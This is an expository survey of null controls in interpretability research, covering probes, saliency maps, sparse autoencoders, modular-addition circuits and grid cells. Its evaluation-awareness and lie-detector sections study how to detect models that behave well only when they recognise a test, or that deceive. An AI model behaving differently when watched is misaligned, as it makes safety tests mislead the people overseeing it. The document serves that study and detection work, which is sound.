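A flexible probe can learn a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. In their *control task* for part-of-speech tagging, which has 45 possible tags, they gave each distinct word one random tag, so "run" might count as a preposition wherever it occurs. A probe can succeed at this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

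They define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. (This is unrelated to the class selectivity of a unit.) These are their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
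| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the random one, so its extra flexibility mostly helped it memorize. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reduce this memorization, but shrinking the hidden layer did, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes each word's identity easier to read, which helps the probe on both tasks. The small difference in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the first layer represents grammar better.

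The method is limited because accuracy on the control task depends on the activations as well as the probe. The random tags are assigned by word, and the activations carry word identity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a probe that prompts the language model. The probe reached 74.48% on the random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although another experiment in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper concludes that random labels do not isolate what the probe learns by itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. A probe that needs more complexity or more training data to reach the same accuracy then scores worse, and it doesn't have to be tuned on a control task.

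Random labels are most informative when they preserve the real labels' relationship with a suspected confounder. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to a correct answer. Transplants from early positions worked more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The study therefore shuffled labels only among activations from the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. All 50 real probes scored higher than their shuffled counterparts, so position alone cannot explain their scores. The average advantage was 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, measured in AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

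### Saliency maps and the choice of task

A *saliency map* is meant to highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's decision. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the score of the chosen class would change with each pixel. *Guided backpropagation* produces cleaner pictures by setting negative gradients to zero as they pass back through each ReLU.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized over 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

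Maps from plain gradients and from a method called GradCAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation gave almost the same map for a bird whether the network was trained or random. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Such maps would be little help in finding a network's errors, because they barely depend on what the network has learned.

Looking at the maps was an unreliable way to judge them. With integrated gradients, another popular method, the outline of the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But the signed map, which shows whether each pixel counts for or against the class, now had a rank correlation of about zero with the original.

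Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that the choice of task confounds the test. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so a trained network should rely on the digit's strokes and a random network will also respond to them. The two networks' saliency maps can then look alike even if the saliency method is faithful to both. In their causal diagram, the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher uses.

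They designed tasks in which the right map was known and differed from what a random network would highlight. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients each highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so both methods passed.

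"Confounding" is a slightly loose word here, because Adebayo and colleagues compared a trained and a random network on the same task and the same image. But a result from ordinary image tasks may not hold on other tasks. Yona and Greenfeld show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, though their evidence consists of example maps. They do not show that it helps on ordinary photographs, where its maps barely changed between the trained and random networks. Their tasks also suggest a better check: whether a map highlights the part of the image known to determine the label.

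### How a sparse autoencoder works

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One hypothesis to explain this is that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, with only a few concepts active at a time. An SAE is meant to recover those directions.

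It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a long list of non-negative numbers *z*, most of them zero. The decoder uses those numbers to add up dictionary directions:

*z* = ReLU(*W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc)

*x̂* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec

Each column of *W*_dec is one direction, and each entry of *z*, called a *latent*, says how much of that direction to use. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ|*z*ⱼ|

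The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second rewards using little of the dictionary, and λ sets the balance.

If a dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, which gives a penalty of 7λ. It is also 5 times the third, which gives a penalty of only 5λ, so training favours the description with one active latent. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the largest entries of *z*. Dictionary size and the form of the loss affect which directions an SAE finds, as a later section explains.

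Researchers then look for a meaning in each latent. Because there are tens of thousands of them, they usually give a language model some texts that activate a latent and ask for a description. A language model then uses the description to predict where else the latent will be active. The accuracy of those predictions is the latent's automated interpretability score.

### Random transformers and partly random autoencoders

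Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on randomised versions of the same models. In the larger models, the interpretability scores for the trained and randomised versions were nearly the same. Scores fell to about chance only in another control, which gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred.

That control suggests that the scores come from latents that respond to single words. A random transformer still turns the same word into similar activations, so an SAE can find a latent for that word, and a description such as "the word *the*" is easy to write and check. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, while in random models most latents stayed tied to one or a few words. The SAEs had therefore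 found different things in the two kinds of model, but the interpretability score did not reflect the difference.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and made the SAE partly random. Most of their experiments used Google's Gemma-2-2B, with a dictionary of 73,728 directions. They tried three baselines. One fixed the encoder at its random starting weights, and another did the same to the dictionary. The mildest let each dictionary direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random start at 0.8 or above.

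The partly random SAEs scored close to ordinary ones. They scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting a concept, such as a person's profession, from a single latent. For *causal editing*, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. Causal editing changes latents so that, for example, the model places Paris in Japan but still treats French as the language spoken there.

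The editing result depends on the mildest baseline. The score was between 0.57 and 0.62 with fully random directions and 0.63 with a random encoder. In one type of SAE, at the same number of active latents, the fully random dictionary also explained only 58% of the variance in activations, compared with 79% for the mildest baseline and 85% for the ordinary SAE.

Training can also change a dictionary direction a great deal while keeping a cosine of 0.8 with its start. The direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to the start, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The mild baseline's good scores show that an SAE can do well without moving its directions far from a random start, but not that random directions are as good as learned ones.

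The prediction test also has a weakness because it picks the best of 73,728 latents for each concept, and in a dictionary that large some latents will track a concept by luck. Even the fully random dictionary matched the ordinary SAE at one setting, where both scored 0.70.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an SAE that reconstructs activations well has found the right directions. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

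Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) give evidence on the other side in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs. They trained SAEs on a trained and an untrained version of Pythia-1B. The SAEs from the trained model scored only slightly higher on automated interpretability, much as Heap and colleagues would expect, but they did significantly better on tests that use human labels. One of these tests predicted concepts from single latents. Another measured how much deleting a few latents reduced a classifier's learned confusion of profession with gender. On such tests, the SAEs from the untrained model did about as well as its raw activations, or worse.

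Part of this advantage comes from the language model. Without any SAE, a probe on the full activations reached 94% for the trained model and 84% for the untrained one, so an SAE had more to find in the trained model. The untrained model scored higher on another test, which measures whether deleting the latents for one class leaves other classes unaffected. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into that result, because the test measures changes in accuracy and the two models started from different accuracies.

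These findings are compatible. Karvonen and colleagues randomized the language model and found that labelled tests can detect what it has learned. Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE and found that some of the same tests can barely distinguish a learned dictionary from a partly random one. A high score on a labelled test is therefore reasonable evidence that the model's activations contain the concept, but only weak evidence that the SAE has found the directions the model uses. Anyone proposing a new SAE should report both baselines, including the fully random dictionary.

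### Probes that read the format of a test

Few researchers can retrain a large language model, but they can choose the prompts they study it with. This choice matters especially in studies of *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Safety tests would be misleading if a model behaved well only when it detected a test. Researchers have therefore trained probes to distinguish benchmark questions from real users' requests, and have taken high accuracy as a sign that the model represents whether it is being tested.

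Benchmark questions also differ in format, since many are multiple-choice while users write freely. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated a prompt's format from whether it is a test, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. She began with the usual comparison between standard benchmarks and the opening messages of real chatbot conversations. The benchmark questions were longer (a median of 248 characters against 113), so she selected conversations of similar length, leaving 1,076 prompts of each kind. She then had another language model rewrite users' requests as benchmark questions. As a rough stand-in for casually worded tests, she used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark.

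The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests:

| Prompts | Probe trained on the usual contrast | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Lines from the dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The ordinary probe had learned to recognise the format, specifically the layout. Rewriting users' requests in a formal, academic style had almost no effect.

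Another confounder remains after training on all four groups. Every prompt labelled as ordinary use, rewritten or not, came from the same collection of conversations, and every prompt labelled as a test came from somewhere else, so the second probe may have learned to recognise the topics that typical users raise. It also classified none of 920 prompts from two well-known safety benchmarks as tests. Either the model does not represent those prompts as tests, or the probe does not measure what it is labelled as measuring.

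Instead of training a classifier, many studies average the activations for prompts that announce a test, average them for prompts that suggest ordinary use, and take the difference as a direction. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows how much this direction depends on the prompts' wording. Noël wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest ordinary use, and wrapped identical tasks in all 36 combinations. For each combination, he measured how well the direction separated tests from real requests in four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights.

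With one pair of wordings, larger models scored higher (a correlation of 0.94 with the logarithm of size). When the announcement of a test stayed the same and only the other wording changed, the correlation changed to −0.82. Across all 36 combinations, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the trend for a given wording was similar when Noël recomputed it on separate halves of the scoring questions. Two earlier studies disagreed about whether evaluation awareness grows with size, and both results fall within the range Noël found by changing the wording.

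Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Different wordings rank the models differently, so averaging over many wordings would help in comparing them, but collecting more questions would hardly help.

Noël also ran a null comparison, in which directions built to contain no information about testing still recovered a substantial part of each published score. Both he and the earlier studies scored directions on artificial multiple-choice questions and real requests, which surface features alone can largely separate. The scoring method also raises the scores because it ignores the sign of the direction and reports the best layer, so even a random direction scores above zero. A published score therefore needs a comparison with random directions scored by the same rule.

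*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses a better set of prompts, 16 pairs that share a task and match in style, length and topic. This controls for the format differences that Devbunova found, but not for wording, which changed the trend in Noël's study even though the tasks were identical. A study that compares models would need several sets of matched pairs.

### Lie detectors that read something else

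Probes for deception have similar problems. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examined eight published probes for truth, lying or deception. In several of the training sets, the lies came with an instruction to lie at the start of the conversation and the truths did not, so a probe could reach high accuracy by detecting that instruction alone.

They built three tests in which a suspected confounder points the wrong way:

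- **Likelihood.** Models usually find true answers more probable. Here, earlier examples reward wrong answers, which makes the false answer the more probable one.
- **Belief of a character.** The model plays someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 and may or may not say so.
- **Obedience.** The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 appears as (13), which breaks the rule, and a false one as [11], which follows it.

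A probe that tracks truth should pass all three tests, while one that tracks obedience will classify the correct sum as a lie. All eight probes failed at least one test. A new linear probe, whose training data included answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three. That is encouraging, but the same team designed the probe and the tests, and the tests don't rule out confounders that nobody has thought to reverse.

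Lin and Liu tested published deception probes for false alarms by giving them text that contains falsehoods but no attempt to deceive, such as sarcasm, an actor rehearsing a line, or a translation of someone else's lie. The probes often flagged this text as deceptive. They may still be useful for finding false statements, but an alarm is not evidence that the model intends to mislead anyone.

### Steering with random directions

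*Steering* tests whether a direction affects a model's behaviour by adding a multiple of that direction to the model's activations while it runs. For example, to find out whether a model behaves well only because it detects a test, a researcher can subtract the "test" direction and see whether the model behaves worse. But any large enough change to the activations can disrupt a model, so worse behaviour alone is weak evidence that the model behaved well because it detected the test.

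The basic control is a random direction of the same length as the test direction. The researcher draws one normally distributed number for each dimension, rescales the vector to that length, and applies it at the same layer and strength. In a made-up example, subtracting the test direction raises the rate of harmful actions in a simulated task from 2% to 10%. If 20 random directions raise it to 8% on average, most of the increase comes from disrupting the model. If they leave it near 2% and none reaches 10%, the formula for random networks gives a p-value of 1/21. Developers who report steering experiments in a *system card*, the safety report published with a model, should give the spread of results for random directions as well as the result for the test direction.

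Directions of equal length may not disrupt the network equally. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a fully random direction is spread over thousands of dimensions, many of which may hardly affect the output. A direction computed from contrasting prompts is more likely to lie where the activations vary a lot. A stricter control is to shuffle the labels of those prompts, recompute the difference between the average activations and rescale it to the original length. The resulting direction has no consistent meaning but follows the natural variation of the activations. Korznikov and colleagues used the same idea in one version of their random dictionaries.

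Even that control cannot distinguish awareness of a test from sensitivity to its format. To separate the two, the researcher needs a direction that distinguishes multiple-choice questions from free-form ones, computed from questions matched on whether they are tests. If subtracting this format direction makes the model misbehave as often as subtracting the test-awareness direction does, the experiment gives no reason to think that the model's good behaviour depended on detecting a test.

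## Testing whether a mechanism found in a few small networks recurs

Researchers rely on null comparisons for large models partly because nobody has worked out everything such a model computes. They can sometimes do this for a very small network. For example, a network that adds two numbers modulo 59 has only 59² = 3,481 possible inputs, so researchers can check a proposed mechanism against all of them.

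Researchers who find a mechanism in a few small networks hope to find the same one in networks that nobody has analysed. To do so, they need the mechanism to recur across different seeds, training settings such as width, tasks and model sizes. The *universality hypothesis* is that similar networks trained on similar tasks develop similar mechanisms. Modular addition has become its standard test case.

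### Adding angles on a clock face

A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, because 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. On a clock face each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, and 30° is the position of 1.

A network can do the same sum if it stores each number as a point on a circle, with coordinates (cos *A*, sin *A*) for a number at angle *A*. It doesn't have the angles themselves, but it can get the coordinates of their sum by multiplying:

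cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*

For 300° and 90°, these come to 0.87 and 0.5, which is the point at 30°. The network then gives every possible answer *c* a score, or logit:

score(*c*) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*

Here *p* is the modulus, and the frequency *k* is a whole number giving how many places apart consecutive numbers are on the circle. The right answer always scores 1.

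Networks use several frequencies because one circle separates neighbouring answers poorly. With a modulus of 59 and a frequency of 1, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.994. At a frequency of 17, the same answer is 104° from the right one and scores −0.24. Adding the scores from a few circles leaves the right answer well ahead.

Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this *clock* algorithm in a small transformer that had generalized long after fitting its training data. In a transformer, attention moves information between positions in the input, weighting it by numbers that also depend on the input. This lets the network multiply one input by another.

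### Averaging the two points instead

If the attention weights are constant, the network can only add or average the two points before its ReLU layer. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that such networks still learn modular addition, using a method they call the *pizza* algorithm.

In the earlier clock-face example of 10 + 3, the average of the two points lies inside the circle, in the direction of 15°. The average of 0 and 1 lies in the same direction, and the average of 7 and 6 lies directly opposite, at 195°. All three pairs add up to 1, and their averages fall on one straight line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to identify which line the average is on. The lines and the narrow wedges around them look like a sliced pizza.

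To turn the line into an answer, the network doubles the angle, which sends both 15° and 195° to 30°. It can do this with absolute values, since |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, and a pair of ReLUs can compute an absolute value. The resulting score is

score(*c*) = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The second factor is the clock formula. The first is the distance of the average from the centre, and it depends on the difference between the two inputs:

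| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Angle between the inputs | Clock score for the right answer | Pizza score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 = 1 | 30° | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 150° | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 180° | 1 | 0 |

When two inputs are opposite each other on a circle, their average is at the centre and contains no information about the answer. For example, the average of 9 and 3 is at the centre, so it can't be used to work out that 9 + 3 = 0 (mod 12). Using several frequencies also helps with this, because inputs that are opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

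To test for this dependence on *a* − *b*, Zhong and colleagues measured how much the right answer's score varies among inputs with the same difference, and divided that by how much it varies among all inputs. They call this ratio *distance irrelevance*. It would be 0 for a network whose scores depend only on the difference, and it was 0.17 for their example pizza network and 0.85 for their example clock network.

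They also cut each network down to a single circle. The pizza network's overall accuracy was then 32.8%, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain values of *a* − *b*, as the pizza formula predicts. The clock network's accuracy did not depend on *a* − *b*. For each of the pizza network's three main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

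The two formulas overlap, so the 75% is not evidence that the network partly uses the clock algorithm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) generated artificial scores from each formula alone and fitted them with the other formula's terms, which explained 81% of the variance in both cases. A researcher who tried only the clock formula could easily mistake 75% or 81% for a success.

### How width and attention change the algorithm

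Zhong and colleagues then mixed ordinary and constant attention. An *attention rate* of 1 gave ordinary attention, 0 gave constant attention, and values in between gave a weighted average. They trained one-layer transformers with attention rates drawn at random between 0 and 1, and in further runs they also drew the width at random, from 32 to 512.

Networks mostly learned the pizza algorithm at low attention rates and the clock at high ones. The change was fairly sharp and came at a higher attention rate in wider networks, so at some intermediate rates a narrow network would learn the clock and a wide one the pizza. Zhong and colleagues suggest that widening a network strengthens its linear layers more than its attention. They drew the settings at random, so the results are good evidence that attention rate and width affect which algorithm a network learns. Someone who trained networks from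 fifty random seeds, with ordinary attention and one width, could have found the clock nearly every time and concluded that it was universal.

However, the comparison leaves out most of the networks, because it covers only runs that reached 100% accuracy on held-out sums and whose number embeddings formed clean circles. Of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy, 34.31% met the standard for circles. Among transformers with two, three and four layers, the shares were 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08%. In some of the others, the embeddings formed lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

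The standard was strict, so some of the excluded networks may have had slightly imperfect circles. Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), which describes circular structure as a "robust empirical regularity" across studies of modular addition, citing Zhong and colleagues among others. Non-circular networks also appeared at low attention rates, so the exclusions may have affected one end of the range more than the other.

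### A pizza network with clock-like scores

In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) analysed a network with constant attention, which should be a pure case of the pizza algorithm. Yet the clock formula fitted the network's scores better, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86 for the pizza formula.

The cause was a weak second signal. Each neuron responded mainly to one frequency but also slightly to twice that frequency. The second response adds a term proportional to

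−cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)) · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

When the inputs are nearly opposite, cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)) is close to −1, so the term raises the right answer's score where the pizza algorithm is weakest. The total then depends much less on *a* − *b*. When Yip and colleagues looked only at the part of the scores that comes from the absolute values, the pizza formula fitted better, at 0.99 against 0.85.

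So the network mainly used the pizza algorithm, although its output looked like the clock algorithm's. A test that uses only the output can therefore misidentify the algorithm.

Yip and colleagues also explained how the ReLU layer doubles the angle. The neurons for one frequency have peaks spread around the circle. Summing their outputs approximates an integral, just as summing the areas of thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve. The integral equals the clock formula times a constant, and the pizza factor multiplies the result.

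They trained 150 more networks with different seeds to see whether this explanation held. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, as the explanation requires. Of those 100, 78 also had closely related input and output angles at every important frequency, and 54 had roughly evenly spaced peaks. The mechanism recurred often, but a full description of the first network would have been wrong in some detail for many of the others.

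### Multiplying matrices or sorting shuffles

The same kind of dispute arose over a harder task, which uses the 120 ways to shuffle five cards, known as the permutation group S₅. Doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. The network receives two shuffles, *a* and *b*, and has to name the single shuffle *ab* that combines them.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks solve the task by multiplying matrices. A shuffle of five cards can be written as a 5 × 5 matrix, with a 1 for each pairing of a card's old and new positions and 0s elsewhere. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. To test a candidate answer *c*, the network multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes *c* and adds up the diagonal, which counts the cards that end up where they started. If *c* is right,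 all five do, and every other candidate scores lower. The clock algorithm is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, two families of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the scores. One was a 4 × 4 version of the tables just described, and the other recorded only whether a shuffle is odd or even. They could recover the matrices for *ab* from the hidden activations. Deleting the 4 × 4 part raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

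Chughtai and colleagues then trained networks on seven groups, with two architectures and four seeds each, and concluded that all the networks used matrix multiplication. But when they trained networks on S₅ from 50 seeds, the networks differed in which families of matrices they used and how many. They interpreted these results as evidence for *weak universality*, in which networks share a general method, and against *strong universality*, in which they also share the specific features and circuits.

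Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same task and architecture but reached a different conclusion. They found that neurons sort shuffles into sets called *cosets*, such as all the shuffles that send card 1 to place 5. A neuron for this set receives a number from each input, and the two numbers cancel if and only if the combined shuffle is in the set. If the neuron is active, the network can therefore rule out every shuffle in the set. The 25 combinations of a card and a place are together enough to identify any shuffle.

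Much of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits this account equally well. Each entry in the table for *ab* records whether *ab* sends a certain card to a certain place, which is what the coset neurons detect, so anyone who looks for the table in the activations should find it under either account. The scores are also the same under both accounts. Applying *ab* and then undoing *c* returns a card to its starting place exactly when *ab* and *c* send it to the same place, so counting returned cards gives the same number as counting shared cosets of this kind.

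Stander and colleagues looked for evidence that would separate the accounts. In 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on S₆, the group of shuffles of six cards, more than 99.2% of neurons took values that clustered by coset to some degree. They also changed the S₅ networks and averaged the results:

| Change to the network | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 0.000002 |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs to each neuron | 100% | 0.000002 |
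| Reverse the sign of the left input only | 0% | 22.39 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | below 0.000000000001 |

These results fit neurons that work by cancellation. If a neuron's two inputs cancel, they still cancel when both change sign, but not when only one does. The absolute value helps because it makes the neuron active whenever the inputs don't cancel, while a ReLU outputs zero if their sum is negative.

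### Testing the explanations with guarantees

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both earlier accounts described individual neurons correctly but did not explain precisely how the neurons work together. In their account, the matrices rearrange a small set of points, and the network has a neuron for every pair of points. This also explains the puzzling earlier result that networks learn one family of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another. The common family needs at least 25 neurons, while the rare one needs at least 100.

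To test an explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. The program uses the explanation to take shortcuts, so it runs faster than checking every input. If the explanation misses something important, the guaranteed minimum will be far below the network's actual accuracy.

Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 networks trained on S₅. The new explanation guaranteed that 45 of them were at least 95% accurate, and took about a third of the time needed to check every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks. Many of those departed from the explanation, for example by lacking neurons for some pairs of points. The coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any network, but this is weaker evidence against it because they had to choose how to turn an informal account into a program.

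They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network they knew could not work as the coset account says, and got results in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but the fact that they didn't gives it little support.

All 100 networks had both of the properties that the earlier studies had found in single neurons, but only about half fitted the fuller explanation. A survey of single neurons would therefore have found no difference among the networks.

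### One abstract algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one method, and that the coset account of shuffles fits the same pattern.

They model the mechanism on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. Suppose we want a number between 0 and 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that meet the first condition are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that meet the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Each list is a coset, and the answer is 10, the only number in both.

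A modulus of 59 is prime, so it has no such divisors. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use *approximate cosets*, sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for one frequency. The neurons for each frequency narrow the answer to a region of that frequency's circle, and the right answer is the number that lies in all of these regions.

This leads to a prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. If it chooses *m* frequencies at random and weights them equally, the right answer will beat every other by more than δ*m*, with probability at least ρ, as long as

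*m* > [2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

where *n* is the modulus. With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, a modulus of 59 needs five frequencies and a modulus of 590 needs only seven. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. There is an exception, which they report. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding use every available frequency, which is 29 for a modulus of 59.

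The study covered networks with one to four layers and many training settings. In the first layer, the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b* at the same frequency fitted nearly all neurons well. Replacing neurons with these fitted sums often preserved the network's accuracy. Fitting later layers of transformers also required waves in *a* + *b*, so the simpler sum does not describe the whole network.

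Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further, arguing that the clock does not arise naturally in these networks. They downloaded the clock network that Zhong and colleagues published and examined the inputs to its ReLU neurons, one frequency at a time. The inputs formed a filled disc, as averaging predicts, rather than the circle the clock predicts. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with ordinary attention and those with constant attention had very similar distributions of neurons.

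A small but statistically significant difference remained between the two architectures, and a few neurons in networks with ordinary attention also carried a wave in *a* + *b*, as the clock predicts. One of Zhong and colleagues' own measures compares how the scores respond to small changes in each input. On this measure, the architectures differed strongly on average, though their ranges overlapped. Attention therefore changes the computation, but the evidence no longer supports two entirely separate algorithms.

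### Choosing the level of description

Whether a mechanism recurs depends on how much detail its description includes:

| Description | How far it recurs in modular addition |
|---|---|
| Each frequency narrows down the answer, and the results are combined | In nearly all the networks that McCracken and colleagues tested |
| The inputs to the first ReLU layer form a disc | Mostly, with either kind of attention, but not when the network receives the two embeddings side by side |
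| The scores depend on *a* − *b* | Varies with attention rate and width |
| The network uses a particular set of frequencies | Varies with the seed |

Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right about the same networks. McCracken and colleagues accept that the clock and pizza circuits can differ greatly in detail, and compare them to two programs that use the same search method with different data structures.

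A more abstract description fits more networks but gives less information about each one. Someone who wants to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong needs to know whether its scores depend on *a* − *b*, which the abstract algorithm does not specify. At the extreme, "the network computes the sum" is true of every accurate network but does not explain how any of them computes it. The approximate-coset account is more useful because it implies a prediction about the number of frequencies, and that prediction could have been wrong.

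A researcher who chooses the level of description after seeing the results can always find one at which the networks agree and another at which they differ. In a fair test, the researcher chooses the description first, states which observations would contradict it, and then examines networks that were not used to form it. The researcher also counts the networks that fit no category, such as Zhong and colleagues' non-circular networks. Some of these may still fit the abstract account, because certain three-dimensional curves are made of waves at different frequencies, but researchers would need to check each network.

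There is less evidence from other tasks. *Assign and Add* (2026) trained a network on arithmetic with variables and found a neuron that closely matched a known solution for modular addition. The pattern's appearance in a different task is encouraging, but the published comparison shows only one neuron.

Large language models may solve similar problems differently. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes Feucht and colleagues' study of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model used the same base-10 addition mechanism that it used for weekdays and hours, rather than a separate clock with twelve positions. Training a network only on addition modulo 12 would not push it to learn this mechanism, so studying such a network would not have revealed it.

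### Grid cells in networks that track position

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute about *grid cells*. These are neurons in rats and other mammals that each fire when the animal is at any of many places, which form a regular hexagonal pattern. One theory is that they help the animal track its position by adding up its movements, which is called path integration.

In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network to take the speed and direction of a simulated animal and predict the activity of simulated *place cells*, each of which fires around one location. About a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like patterns of activity. Nobody had built these patterns in, so the result suggested that the task itself leads to grid cells. But the patterns depended on dropout, a training setting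 that the task does not require.

Sorscher and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells through the lens of pattern formation*, offered a mathematical explanation for the hexagonal grids. The network has to reproduce the activity of many place cells using a limited number of hidden units. If the place cells are alike and evenly spread, it does this most efficiently when the hidden units' activity forms waves across the room. If each place cell is also surrounded by a ring of inhibition, waves of one length work best. Requiring the hidden units' activity to be non-negative then favours combinations of three waves at 60° to one another, which add up to a hexagonal grid.

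The explanation includes several conditions besides the task. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, training settings and targets to test how much these conditions matter. Most networks learned to track position, but only about a tenth of those developed grid-like units. These units generally did not appear in networks trained to report plain coordinates, or in networks whose simulated place cells had no inhibitory surround. When there was a surround, whether they appeared depended on its width, which also set the spacing of the grid.

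These results contradict the claim that learning to track position is enough to produce grid cells. The one-tenth figure is harder to interpret because it depends on which settings the researchers included. Including more networks that met the theory's conditions would have raised the figure, even though grid cells would still arise in the same way.

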